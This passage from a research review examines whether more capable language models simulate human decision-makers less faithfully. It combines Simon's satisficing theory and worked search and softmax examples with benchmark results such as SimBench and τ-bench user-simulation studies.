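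The effect of the number of options is more informative. An optimiser's threshold depends on the cost of one more calculation and how much it might gain, and neither changes when the list has thirty more options. Yet in the ordinary version, the stopping level for short calculations rose from about $10 with ten options to about $16 with forty. Because the amounts followed a known distribution, one can calculate the effort cost that would make each level optimal for someone who cares only about average winnings. It is about 32 cents per short calculation with ten options and only 6 cents with forty. It is hard to see why the same kind of calculation should be five times as tiresome in a shorter list. Simon's account fits better, if students expected more from a longer list and raised their aspirations accordingly.

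However, part of this rise may come from the method. If a student worked through all ten options but misjudged which was best, the method would count them as having stopped at a low amount, even though they had searched the whole list. This is more likely in short lists and would lower the estimated level there.

In the random-moment version, a better option becomes less likely to count as the two minutes pass, so an optimiser should accept smaller and smaller amounts. Caplin and colleagues found no sign of this decline. They suggest that students were using a rule of thumb that works fairly well in many settings, as Simon had proposed. But the incentives may have had some effect, because the stopping level was lower than in the ordinary version in four of the six conditions.

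Caplin and colleagues rejected an alternative model in which students examined every option but made arithmetic mistakes. The fitted model needed implausibly large errors and still predicted that students would do much better on the long, difficult lists than they did.

The order of search mattered too. About 53% of the students in the random-moment version tended to search the screen from top to bottom, and these students did worse when the best option was near the bottom. Predicting a particular person's choice would require knowing their search order as well as their aspiration level.

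These conditions were unusually favourable to optimal search because the instructions included a graph of how the amounts were distributed, which Simon's house seller does not have. The students still behaved more like satisficers, which is good evidence for his theory. However, Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) tracked people's eyes while they chose between options under time pressure, and found a stopping rule that combined features of satisficing and optimal search.

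### Rescher's cognitive economy

Rescher, whose term Su and colleagues borrowed, studied how people ought to pursue knowledge. In *Cognitive Economy* (1989), he treats inquiry as an activity that uses resources, such as time, effort and money, and brings benefits, such as understanding and practical guidance. A rational inquirer tries to get a good return on those resources. Rescher argues that this is why scientists start with simple hypotheses. A simple hypothesis takes less effort to work with, even if nature isn't simple, and they can complicate it when the evidence requires.

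Both he and Simon start from the fact that thinking takes time and effort, but satisficing is not always economical. In the table of thresholds, a searcher who holds out for 0.95 is satisficing, since they take the first offer that meets their standard. They are also very wasteful, because they spend 0.4 on search for an offer only 0.075 better than the one they would have accepted with a threshold of 0.8. A doctor who compares every available test and orders the single most informative one may be economical with the patient's time without satisficing.

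Rescher's idea is closer to Stigler's than to Simon's in that it involves weighing effort against benefits. It also gives less specific predictions about behaviour. Satisficing specifies when a search ends, so an experimenter can look for the stopping point. Cognitive economy could favour a long list of obvious facts or a short list of powerful ones, depending on how much effort each takes to produce and how useful it is. Su and colleagues saw a departure from human habits when GPT-4.1 shortened its lists to a few general facts, but one could equally well call the change economical.

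### Programs with human limits

Simon also tried to simulate people. In the mid-1950s he, Allen Newell and the programmer Cliff Shaw began writing programs that solved logic problems, and later puzzles and chess problems. Their General Problem Solver compared the current situation with the goal, picked a difference between them and looked for a step that would reduce it. Simon (1992) noted that the psychologists Otto Selz and Karl Duncker had already studied this method, called means-ends analysis, in people.

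Newell and Simon counted a program as a theory of human thinking only if it predicted the path a person took through a problem, including any detours and dead ends. To test this, they gave a person the same problem as the program, asked them to think aloud, and compared the transcript with the program's record of its own steps. A program that found a shorter proof than the person did would have been a worse simulation, even though it was better at logic. Gigerenzer and Goldstein write that Simon cared more about whether the models matched human behaviour, while Newell was more drawn to formal languages.

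To get this match, Newell and Simon built human limits into their account of problem solving. *Human Problem Solving* (1972) describes a person as a system that does one thing at a time, can hold only a handful of items in short-term memory, and needs several seconds to store a new one in long-term memory. Anyone with those limits has to search selectively. The chess program they wrote with Shaw in the 1950s could do this by satisficing, considering moves one by one and playing the first whose value reached a set level. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, played far better chess than that program, but it searched very differently from a person, examining hundreds of millions of positions a second.

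Simon expected machines and people to have different strengths. In 1955 he guessed that on a broad intelligence test, each would look like a genius on the parts where the other looked like a "moron". He made programs behave like people by writing human limits into them, so a language model without those limits would need some other source of human likeness, such as the human writing it learned from.

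## Does satisficing theory by itself predict an inverted U?

It does not. Simon's theory is about how people choose, and nothing in it covers a machine with different limits that plays a person. To get from his theory to the curve that Su and colleagues described, one needs an argument with four premises:

1. People choose under limits on their knowledge, time and computing power.
2. A simulator acts on its own limits, and not on those of the person it plays.
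3. Capability loosens a model's limits.
4. Weak models are more limited than people, and strong models are less limited.

Only the first of the four is Simon's. If all four are true, weak simulators choose worse than people, strong simulators choose better, and a model somewhere in between has limits that happen to match people's. As capability grows, fidelity then rises up to that model and falls beyond it.

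The curve changes shape if any one of the premises is dropped. If people had no limits, models would keep becoming more like them as capability increased. If capability did not loosen a model's limits, there would be no reason to expect a trend. If even the weakest models were less limited than people, fidelity would only fall as capability increased.

The claim that simulators act on their own limits is the easiest to doubt, because a simulator is meant to do what the person would do. A model that can predict how long people search and which mistakes they make could reproduce both, and a stronger model would presumably predict them better. Fidelity would then rise with capability even though people satisfice. Simon and Newell's own programs followed human limits rather than the computer's.

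How developers train language models gives reasons for both views. *Diversity Without Fidelity* (Andric, 2026) says a language model starts out as a "distribution matcher" that imitates human writing, including its mistakes. Post-training then rewards answers that are correct or that people prefer, which may teach the model to solve the customer's problem when it should be playing the customer.

### An example with search

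The search problem with offers spread evenly between 0 and 1 illustrates the argument. Suppose that inspecting an offer takes a more capable simulator less effort, and that each simulator uses the best threshold for its search cost c, which is 1 − √(2c). If people have a search cost of 0.02, their threshold is 0.8.

| Simulator | Search cost | Threshold | Offers inspected (average) | Accepted offer (average) | Distance from people (TVD) |
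|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.125 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.750 | 0.39 |
| Middle | 0.02 | 0.80 | 5 | 0.900 | 0 |
| Strong | 0.00005 | 0.99 | 100 | 0.995 | 0.82 |

The last column compares how often people and the simulator stop after one offer, after two, and so on. The middle simulator matches people exactly. The strong one gets the best offers and is the least like a person, because it keeps looking long after people stop.

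This example uses the optimiser's formula, which Simon did not think people follow. But his own account of aspirations supports the same conclusion. He expected standards to rise when good options are easy to find, and a simulator that searches with little effort finds them more easily.

But if the simulator adopts the person's aspiration level, it stops searching where the person would, however little effort each offer takes, so capability no longer matters. A developer can set this level directly, for example by telling a simulated customer to accept any refund of at least $40. A strong model should follow that instruction at least as reliably as a weak one, so satisficing in this strict sense gives no reason to expect simulators to become less human as models grow more capable.

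### An example with mistakes

People also differ from a perfect chooser by making mistakes. A common way to model this is the softmax rule, which goes back to the psychologist Duncan Luce. If one option is better than another by an amount d, the probability of choosing it is

P(better) = 1 / (1 + e^(−λd))

Here λ is the chooser's precision. At zero precision the choice is a coin toss, and at high precision the chooser almost always takes the better option. Larger mistakes are also rarer. With a precision of 1, a person picks the better option 73% of the time when d is 1 and 95% when d is 3. In 1995 the economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey extended this idea to games, where each player also allows for the other players' mistakes. They called this quantal response equilibrium.

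Suppose that d is 1 and people have a precision of 1. Simulators with precisions of 0.1, 1 and 5 pick the better option 52%, 73% and 99% of the time. The middle simulator matches people again, while the weak one is 21 percentage points too low and the strong one is 26 too high. The strong simulator reproduces people's choices less well than a coin toss, which would be 23 points off.

Now suppose the simulator sometimes acts and sometimes predicts. When it predicts, it picks the better option as often as it estimates people do. In this example, the estimate is 50% for the weak model, 65% for the middle one, and 73%, the correct rate, for the strong one.

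| Share of occasions on which the simulator predicts | Weak: gap from people | Middle: gap from people | Strong: gap from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 21 points | 0 points | 26 points |
| 50% | 22 points | 4 points | 13 points |
| 80% | 23 points | 6 points | 5 points |
| 100% | 23 points | 8 points | 0 points |

When the strong simulator bases half of its choices on prediction, it trails the middle one by 9 points instead of 26. When it bases more than about three-quarters of them on prediction, it is the closest to people and the inverted U disappears.

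Both examples are hypothetical. Nobody has measured these search costs or precisions in simulators, and other values would move or remove the peak.

### Do simulators expect people to be limited?

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, tested how models simulate people's choices between gambles. For example, a 50% chance of $16 is worth $8 on average, but many people would prefer a guaranteed $7. They used 9,831 such problems from choices13k, a large collection that records what share of people chose each gamble. At least 15 people had answered each problem.

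The models either chose as if they were a participant, predicted what one participant would choose, or estimated the percentage of people who would choose each gamble. Liu and colleagues ran every task with and without a request to think step by step, and the table shows the results with the request. A gamble's expected value is its average payout. People's own choices had a correlation of 0.48 with the gamble that had the higher expected value.

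| Model | Acting: correlation with expected value | Predicting: correlation with expected value | Acting: correlation with people | Predicting: correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus | not tested | 0.76 | not tested | 0.58 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

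The stronger models followed expected value much more closely than people did, as expected if simulators act on their own limits. They did so just as closely when they predicted someone else's choice. So in this experiment, asking for a prediction did not make the models allow for human limits, although in theory it could.

However, the match with people levels off rather than falling. A simulator that always chose the higher expected value would have a correlation of 0.48 with people, while GPT-4o's was 0.61. On the few problems where GPT-4o departed from expected value, it must therefore have tended to do so in the same direction as people. It seems to have encoded some information about how people choose but used little of it.

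Written step-by-step reasoning mattered at least as much as the choice of model. Without it, the acting models' correlations with expected value ranged from 0.18 to 0.42, all below the human figure, but even the smallest model slightly exceeded that figure when it reasoned step by step.

The prompt may explain part of the lean. It described the person as choosing "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received", so a model that picked the higher expected value was arguably following instructions. The prompt is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that models in reasoning mode maximise expected gains even without explicit instructions for the task.

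Asking for percentages helped a little. For the two GPT-4 models, the correlation with expected value fell to about 0.85, and the average squared error against people's choices fell from about 0.16 to between 0.12 and 0.13. Some of that improvement came from the answer format rather than a better understanding of people. With step-by-step thinking, a model gave the same answer to a problem every time, so its simulated participants were unanimous, whereas percentages can represent a split such as 70 to 30.

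GPT-4o could also predict less rational choices. When Liu and colleagues asked it what monkeys would choose, its predictions became less rational and closer to what the human participants had chosen.

A second experiment, which suggests where the models' view of people comes from, compared how people and models infer preferences from choices. Earlier participants had ranked 47 choices between bundles of sweets by how strongly each one suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet. Someone who gives up two other sweets to get it probably likes it more than someone who gives up one. People are very good at this, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.98 with those of a rational model. The language models' correlation with people rose from 0.66 for Llama-3-8B to 0.97 for GPT-4o, with no sign of a fall. The four premises imply this result for a task on which people are already close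 to optimal.

People made these inferences by assuming that the chooser was rational. Psychologists have also found that people expect others to be closer to risk-neutral than they are themselves. A language model could have learned the assumption of rationality from human writing, and would then overestimate how rational people are, as people themselves do. The error would come mostly from a mistaken theory of human behaviour rather than from the model's own limits, and better data on what people do could correct it.

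Other studies also find that simulators do too well to match people. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) reviews earlier work in which simulated participants answered questions more accurately than people, and simulated pupils and web searchers had trouble setting aside what the model knows. Hu and colleagues, whose benchmark includes problems from choices13k, found that models reproduced survey opinions better than choices between gambles. This fits the argument because a strong model can drift towards the best answer to a gamble, while opinion questions usually have no best answer. But gambles and opinion surveys differ in many other ways that could also explain the result.

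Choosing well and predicting people are also partly separate skills. *S1CogBench* (Hou, 2026) compared seven small models on psychological tasks, including one where the player must work out a hidden rule for sorting cards. Nox sorted the most cards correctly (32%, compared with 25% for guessing), but it predicted people's choices worse than giving every option equal probability would. Minitaur, which its developer had trained on human behaviour, predicted them best. This contrast depends partly on how the models chose their answers, because Minitaur also sorted best when every model took its most probable option. On a task about exploring two uncertain rewards, Nox was the best of the seven at both choosing and predicting people's choices.

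### Does capability loosen the limits that matter?

Whether weak models are more limited than people depends on the task. A small language model can read forty product descriptions faster than a person can, but it may add up their prices less reliably. It could therefore both search too long and miscalculate.

Some apparent limits may also persist as models grow more capable. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) asked 12 models to choose between standard and premium versions of everyday products, such as jam. Each question included a cue, for example that the shopper had just earned a small reward, or that this was an ordinary purchase. Such cues sway people, perhaps because their attention is limited. If limited attention also explained the models' choices, stronger models should be less easily swayed.

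The two largest of four Qwen models were less sensitive to the cues than the two smallest, but the largest of three Gemma models was about three times as sensitive as the smallest. Step-by-step reasoning increased the effect in two of the Qwen models and reduced it in none. The leading commercial models in the study were more sensitive on average than the largest Qwen model.

This is evidence against a general link between capability and looser limits. However, a cue about a treat is useful information about what the shopper wants, so a strong model that responds to it may be interpreting the request well. Sun and colleagues suggest that models may infer the user's preferences from the context.

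Precision is closer to the quantity the argument depends on, and Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, estimated it for models and people. They gave three pairs of gambles, in many variants, to 20 models and 360 people. When the odds were stated and the outcomes were gains, the fitted precision was 96 for people, between 815 and 1,000 for three leading reasoning models, and between 27 and 221 for four conversational ones. (The scale differs from that of the softmax example.) All three reasoning models and three of the four conversational ones were therefore above the human level, which leaves few models below it, where fidelity should be rising.

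None of the leading models closely resembled people. The conversational model Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest correlation with human choices, at 0.42, and the reasoning models resembled people less. Among open models, larger ones tended to be closer both to people and to a perfect maximiser of expected payoffs. This is compatible with an inverted U, because models on the rising side of the curve should become more like both as they grow more capable. Evidence for the falling side would have to come from comparing conversational models with reasoning models, but those differ in training as well as capability.

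Another problem with comparing these precisions is that the human figure pools 360 people with different tastes for risk, whereas a model's figure comes from asking the same model each question ten times. The human group would look imprecise even if each person were perfectly consistent. Some of the gap may therefore reflect a lack of variety among simulated people rather than sharper thinking by any one of them.

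### An inverted U in accuracy

Psychologists in Simon's tradition did find an inverted U, but in people's accuracy. Goldstein and Gigerenzer (2002), in *Models of Ecological Rationality*, studied a simple rule for questions such as which of two cities is larger. The rule is to choose the name you recognise if you recognise only one. They asked about a dozen Americans and Germans whether San Diego or San Antonio had more people. About two-thirds of the Americans and all of the Germans correctly chose San Diego. About half of the Germans had never heard of San Antonio.

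Goldstein and Gigerenzer explain the effect with three sisters in Paris who take a test on the 100 largest German cities. The youngest recognises none of them and guesses, so she gets 50% right. The eldest recognises all of them and knows a little about each, which gets her 60%. The middle sister recognises half. When she recognises only one city in a pair, choosing it is right 80% of the time, and when she recognises both she does as well as her elder sister. Randomly drawn pairs contain exactly one city she recognises 50.5% of the time, neither 24.7% of the time, and both 24.7% of the time. Her expected score is

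0.505 × 0.8 + 0.247 × 0.5 + 0.247 × 0.6 ≈ 0.68

She beats the eldest because she can guess that a city she recognizes is larger than one she doesn't. Larger cities are more famous, but someone who has heard of every city can't use recognition to tell them apart. If the accuracy of recognition and the accuracy of a person's other knowledge both stay fixed as they learn more names, the peak appears whenever recognition is the more accurate of the two.

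The effect also appeared under more realistic conditions. Goldstein and Gigerenzer simulated a learner who came to recognise 83 German cities in order of their fame among students in Chicago. As the learner recognised more cities, accuracy rose and then fell. When the learner also learned nine useful facts about each city, the curve nearly flattened. In an experiment, 22 students followed the recognition rule in 90% of the cases where it applied.

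This curve plots accuracy against knowledge, whereas the claim about simulators relates fidelity to capability. The same mechanism would not make a strong language model less accurate, because the model probably knows the populations and doesn't need to rely on recognition. But such a model could still simulate a person badly. To play the middle sister, it would have to know which names she had never heard of. If it answered from its own knowledge, it could be right about nearly every pair, while she is right about only 68% of them.

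### Predictions that separate this account from its rivals

Post-training is the main alternative explanation for a fall in fidelity. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) argues that post-training teaches models to expect behaviour that people approve of, such as cooperating, although people also bluff and retaliate. Post-training may also make a model's answers too uniform. The account based on limits differs from these post-training explanations in five predictions.

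**Errors should lean towards optimising.** A simulator with looser limits than people should search longer, calculate better and choose the higher payoff more often. Looser limits don't explain why a simulator lowers its own payoff by being too generous in a bargaining game, or why its answers are merely too similar. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models and found that general-purpose ones predicted the average human response fairly well but underestimated how much people differ. An optimising simulator should get the average wrong too, unless people are already close to the best choice.

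**The peak should move with the difficulty of the task and people's expertise.** In the softmax example, the middle simulator best matches people who pick the better option 73% of the time. For experts who pick it 95% of the time, the strong simulator is off by 4 points and the middle one by 22. Harder tasks should move the peak towards weaker models, provided the tasks are harder for people than for models. The students in Caplin and colleagues' study missed the best option far more often in long lists of hard calculations than in short lists of easy ones, so for the same set of simulators, the peak should fall at different points for the two kinds of list. If post-training simply made models worse at imitation, we would not expect the peak to follow human skill.

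**Base models should show the inverted U as well.** This prediction is risky because a better base model should reproduce more of people's mistakes. Early evidence favours post-training as the cause. Binz and colleagues found that post-training makes models less human-like, and Shapira and colleagues found that base models predicted people's moves in repeated games better than their post-trained versions in 213 of 235 comparisons.

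**Asking for a prediction should remove the fall if the model has learned how people behave.** Liu and colleagues' results count against this for gambles. For opinions, *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* compares the error when a model writes out 30 simulated answers with the error when it states percentages. Simulating raised the error by 9% for GPT-3.5 and 21% for GPT-4, and by 21% for Anthropic's Haiku and 44% for its larger model, Opus. In both families, the stronger model had the larger gap between the accuracy of its stated percentages and that of its simulated answers. This resembles the predicted pattern, but the questions were about politics, values and which books people would read, which have no best answer for a strong model to approach. Something other than looser limits must therefore be widening the gap.

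**Imposing human limits on a strong simulator should repair it only if they are the right kind of limits.** Restricting its search also would not correct wrong preferences. If the strong simulator in the search example keeps its threshold of 0.99 but has to stop after five offers, it inspects 4.9 offers on average, almost the same as people. Yet its distance from people rises from 0.82 to 0.88, because it nearly always stops at exactly five, while people often stop after one or two and sometimes after ten. Lowering its threshold to 0.8 instead would bring the distance to zero.

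Random noise is also a poor substitute for a limit. Raising a model's temperature setting makes its choice of words more random but, unlike the softmax rule, does not make serious mistakes rarer than minor ones. Andric raised the temperature in simulated negotiations that almost always ended without agreement, and this did not restore a human-like range of outcomes.

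## Do more capable models simulate people less well?

The answer depends on the task. When models estimate how people answer fixed questions, more capable models match people more closely, and neither of the two largest studies found a decline in accuracy as capability rose. When models play customers in a conversation, fidelity is only weakly related to capability, and in two model families most newer models are less like people than an older one. In strategic games, leading models overshoot human behavior, but there is little evidence on weaker models.

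### Fixed questions

Hu and colleagues built SimBench from 20 datasets of human responses to tasks including moral dilemmas, gambles, personality questionnaires, joke ratings and factual quizzes. For each question, the model receives a description of the group that answered it and estimates the share of the group that chose each option. The benchmark has 7,167 test cases about broad populations and 6,343 about narrower groups, such as people aged 30 to 49.

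Hu and colleagues tested 45 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters on SimBench. They asked post-trained models to state a percentage for each option, and for base models they used the probability the model gave each option's letter. SimBench therefore tests prediction and doesn't require any model to act as a user.

The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80 out of 100. Ten models scored below zero, which means they did worse than an even split. Scores rose log-linearly with size, which means that each tenfold increase in parameters added roughly the same number of points. These are some of the post-trained models:

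| Model | Parameters | SimBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 billion | −12.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | 23.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 billion | 27.6 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 405 billion | 28.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | undisclosed | 34.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | undisclosed | 40.8 |

The rise slows in the Qwen family after 32 billion parameters. Going from 32 to 72 billion added only 4 points, compared with the roughly 12 expected if the gain per tenfold increase in size had stayed the same as between 3 and 32 billion. Scores may be levelling off, but they did not fall.

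Scores also rose with capability. Across eight models, SimBench scores correlated at 0.94 with MMLU-Pro, a difult test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 0.71 for Chatbot Arena ratings and 0.48 for a mathematics competition. Hu and colleagues conclude that simulation depends more on broad knowledge than on specialised skill. That is plausible, but eight models are too few to rank the benchmarks with confidence. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.69 to 0.99 for the MMLU-Pro correlation and about 0.01 to 0.94 for the Arena correlation.

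Extra reasoning made little difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 39.46 when it reasoned before answering, slightly less than without it, while o4-mini's score rose from 27.77 to 28.99 when it reasoned for longer. Asking GPT-4.1 to think step by step lowered its score from 34.55 to 33.11.

Instruction-tuning had a larger effect, and its direction depended on how much people disagreed. Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. On questions where nearly everyone gave the same answer, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank steadily as human answers became more varied, and tuning lowered the score on the most divisive questions. A benchmark with more divisive questions could therefore rank the same models differently.

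Even the best models did very poorly on a few datasets, which covered manipulative personality traits, belief in conspiracy theories and ratings of jokes. Their predictions were often worse than assuming that answers split evenly. Hu and colleagues suspect that post-training discourages models from representing such views. If so, making models larger would not remove this limit on fidelity.

### Models that differ only in scale

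SimBench's models differ in training data and design as well as size. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2026) removed most of the differences other than size by testing 85 base models with the same design and source of training text. The models have 0.2 billion to 12 billion parameters, and the computation used to train them varies a hundredfold. For each amount of computation, Ziems and colleagues used the best balance between model size and quantity of text.

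They tested how well the models predicted three things: how demographic groups in 17 countries and regions answered the World Values Survey; which options participants chose in the experiments in Psych-101, the predecessor of the collection that Binz and colleagues used; and how people in a long-running American survey would answer in 2019, given their answers in earlier years. Error fell steadily as training compute increased in all three. A straight line on logarithmic scales explained 85% of the variation for the values survey, 97% for the experiments and 88% for the forecasts.

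Ziems and colleagues then tested 35 mostly larger base models, with up to 70 billion parameters, from seven families. They combined each model's results on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming into one capability score. This score explained 60% of the variation in the models' error for Canadian opinions but only 6% for Pakistani opinions. The relationship tended to be stronger for countries whose cities appear more often in web text.

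Ziems and colleagues also estimate that error for Myanmar would approach zero with 83 times as much computation. This figure should not be taken literally, because extending the same straight line slightly further would make the error negative, which is impossible. The forecasts of individual lives look much less promising. The best model predicted 65% of the 2019 answers correctly, and they estimate that another 5 percentage points would take more than 1,000 times the computation.

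The exceptions matter most for the inverted U. Ziems and colleagues report that scale did not improve the simulation of risk aversion, or of how people learn when the rewards of different options are related. If larger models had become worse at these tasks, that would be good evidence for the inverted U. The table shows the results for five of the 22 experiments, where a negative slope means that error fell as capability rose.

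| Experiment | 85 controlled models: variation explained by compute | 35 other models: slope of error against capability | p-value of slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices between gambles (choices13k) | 59% | −0.02 | below 0.01 |
| Choices between gambles (an earlier competition) | 57% | −0.01 | 0.13 |
| Options with related rewards | 0% | −0.02 | below 0.01 |
| Category learning, with and without amnesia | 89% | 0.00 | 0.31 |
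| Search among a very large number of options | 71% | +0.01 | 0.58 |

Where simulation did not improve with capability, it mostly stayed flat, and it did not clearly get worse in any experiment. Among the 35 models, error decreased with capability in 20 of the 22 experiments, significantly so in 15. Error increased only in the search experiment, and that increase was small enough that it could be due to chance. Even the task with related rewards, which showed no trend in the controlled models, improved with capability in the other set.

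More capable models predicted people's choices between gambles better in choices13k, but not reliably better in the earlier competition. In that competition, models with lower error also did not favour the person's actual choice more often.

To check whether the flat results came from the prompts, Ziems and colleagues trained models with between 0.5 billion and 8 billion parameters on Psych-101 and retested them on five of the weakest tasks. Larger models did significantly better on one of the five. Performance on the other four stayed flat across model sizes, although larger models did clearly better on two comparison tasks after the same training.

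A straight-line fit can miss a peak in fidelity, because a rise followed by an equal fall has an average slope of zero. A peak is most likely in the search experiment, since fidelity improved with compute among the controlled models and showed no trend among the others. That experiment is also the closest of these tasks to the search that Simon described. But a plateau, or differences between the seven model families, would produce the same results. The study also covers only base models, none of which is nearly as capable as today's leading models.

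### Playing a customer

Zhou and colleagues compared simulated customers with real people on 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench. They recruited 451 US adults to play the customer and collected three conversations for each task. The participants received the same kind of instructions as a simulator and talked to the same agent, GPT-5.2. Afterwards, they rated the agent's efficiency, how human it seemed and whether they would use it again. Zhou and colleagues then had 31 models play the customer in the same tasks.

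They combined the results in the User-Sim Index, which averages six scores from 0 to 100. Four compare the customers' messages: their style, how they provide information, how they handle uncertainty and questions, and how they react when things go wrong. A fifth compares the agent's success rates with simulators and with people, and the sixth compares the ratings. For each feature of the messages, the score is

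100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

where M is how often the feature appears with the simulator and H is how often it appears with people. For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages contained a polite expression such as "please", compared with 15.3% of people's, which gives a score of 48. Only 1.0% of its messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's, which gives a score of 7.

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 on the index. When Zhou and colleagues compared the groups of human participants with one another, the score was 92.7.

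| | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Style | 87.4 | 45.1 |
| Information | 97.9 | 86.6 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 |
| Reactions | 93.5 | 87.6 |
| Agent's success | 91.9 | 88.1 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 |
| **Index** | **92.7** | **76.0** |

Zhou and colleagues found gaps between people and simulators in all four kinds of behaviour:

- **Style.** Simulators are wordy and uniformly polite. In one task, a person returning an air purifier identified himself with "Daiki Johnson 80273", while GPT-4o put the same details in full sentences and later thanked the agent.
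- **Information.** Simulators tend to give identifying details early and all at once. UserLM-8B, a model trained to imitate users, included 4.8 items such as order numbers per message, compared with 2.6 for people.
- **Clarification.** GPT-4o expressed uncertainty in 14.6% of its messages, twice as often as people, even when its instructions were clear. UserLM-8B did so in only 3.0%.
- **Reactions.** When the agent found the wrong booking, a person repeated "Wrong reservation". GPT-4o apologised and suggested something else to do. It changed its approach in 19.1% of messages, compared with 8.4% for people.

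These differences mostly make the agent's job easier. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators, but lower with the four models trained specifically to imitate users or talk like people. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower rate to these models' difficulty in following the task instructions, since they did not behave much like people in other respects.

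### Does the index fall as models improve?

Zhou and colleagues plotted the index against Arena ratings and found that the index rose reliably with rating only in the GPT series. Their scores for individual models show more of the pattern. The table lists each family's models roughly from oldest to newest, which is not always the order of capability because the table includes both small and large versions.

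| Family | User-Sim Index |
|---|---|
| GPT | 3.5 Turbo 62.1, 4o 71.2, 4o mini 72.1, 5 mini 71.5, 5 72.4, 5.1 73.5 |
| Claude | 3 Haiku 61.8, 3.5 Sonnet 66.0, 3.7 Sonnet 60.3, Sonnet 4 62.0, Opus 4 59.2, Haiku 4.5 63.2 |
| Gemini | 2.0 Flash 74.7, 2.5 Flash 61.9, 2.5 Flash-Lite 69.6, 3 Pro 67.6, 3 Flash 62.4, 3.1 Pro 61.7 |
| Qwen | 2.5-7B 69.5, 3-235B 71.1, 3-Next-80B 68.4 |
| Llama | 3.3-70B 64.6, 4 Maverick 73.7 |

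Most of the rise in the GPT series comes from the jump between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The later models are all within about two points of GPT-4o.

Scores in the Claude series come closest to an inverted U. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about four points more than the older Claude 3 Haiku and almost seven more than Claude Opus 4. Both differences are much larger than the variation between groups of participants, which was less than one point. However, only one model comes before the peak, and the newest model, Haiku 4.5, scored between Opus 4 and 3.5 Sonnet. In the Gemini series, the oldest model scored highest, so scores fell without first rising.

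The falls in the index come from the scores for how the simulators write. Between Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the score for reactions dropped by 32 points, information by 22, clarification by 19 and style by 8. The other two scores rose slightly, so the newer model affected the agent's success a little more like people do. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has one of the lowest indexes, but the gap between the agent's success rates with it and with people was no larger than the gap between different groups of people.

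The scores for reactions are also the least reliable. Zhou and colleagues counted words and phrases in all messages, without checking whether the agent had just made a mistake. The formula is also sensitive to small differences in rare behaviours. If people are accusatory in 1% of messages, a simulator that is never accusatory scores 0, while one that is accusatory in 2% of messages scores 67.

Zhou and colleagues repeated the test with five simulators and a different agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro. This time the GPT series showed a peak, with 65.5 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 74.6 for GPT-4o and 70.8 for GPT-5 mini. But they ran each task only once and still used the human conversations with GPT-5.2 for comparison. The peak appeared with one agent but not the other, so it is weak evidence for a general law.

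### Tests of newer models

Phan, Huynh and colleagues (October 2026) tested more recent models in *MIMESIS*. They trained a simulator, also called MIMESIS, on human conversations and on people's own explanations of what they were thinking, and compared it with Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and the small Qwen3.5 models they had built it from. The SOUL-Index in the table combines tests of conversation, social simulation, cognition, role play and judgement. The last column shows how often a GPT-5.5 agent succeeded on τ-bench.

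| Simulator | SOUL-Index | Conversation score | Agent's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 45.7 | 45.9 | 47.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 50.5 | 48.9 | 48.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 | 62.5–64.9 | 56.0–57.4 | 82.4–84.4% |
| People | | | 63.6% |

The leading models score clearly better than the small ones on the SOUL-Index. However, the agent's success rate with them is slightly further from its rate with people (19 to 21 percentage points, compared with 15 to 16 for the small models), and the error is in the opposite direction. If the agent's success rises steadily with the simulator's capability, some model in between must match the human rate, and a plot of closeness to people against capability would show an inverted U. Phan and colleagues did not test an untrained model from that middle range. Such a match could be accidental if the simulator were too clumsy on some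 tasks and too helpful on others.

Phan and colleagues' human figure is exactly the 63.6% that Zhou and colleagues reported for GPT-5.2. If Phan and colleagues reused that result, part of the excess with the leading simulators may come from GPT-5.5 being a better agent than GPT-5.2.

Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, found that the ranking of models can depend on the prompt. They compared agents' success with simulated users to their success in 483 of the human conversations from Zhou and colleagues' study. With the ordinary prompt, the gap between the two success rates was 21 percentage points for both Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, and 9 for GPT-5.4 Mini. When they added a persona and examples based on real conversations, the gap grew to 32 points for Llama, shrank to 12 for Gemini, and barely changed for GPT-5.4 Mini, at 10. The two newer models seem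 to have handled the personas better, so a test with only the ordinary prompt would understate what Gemini could do.

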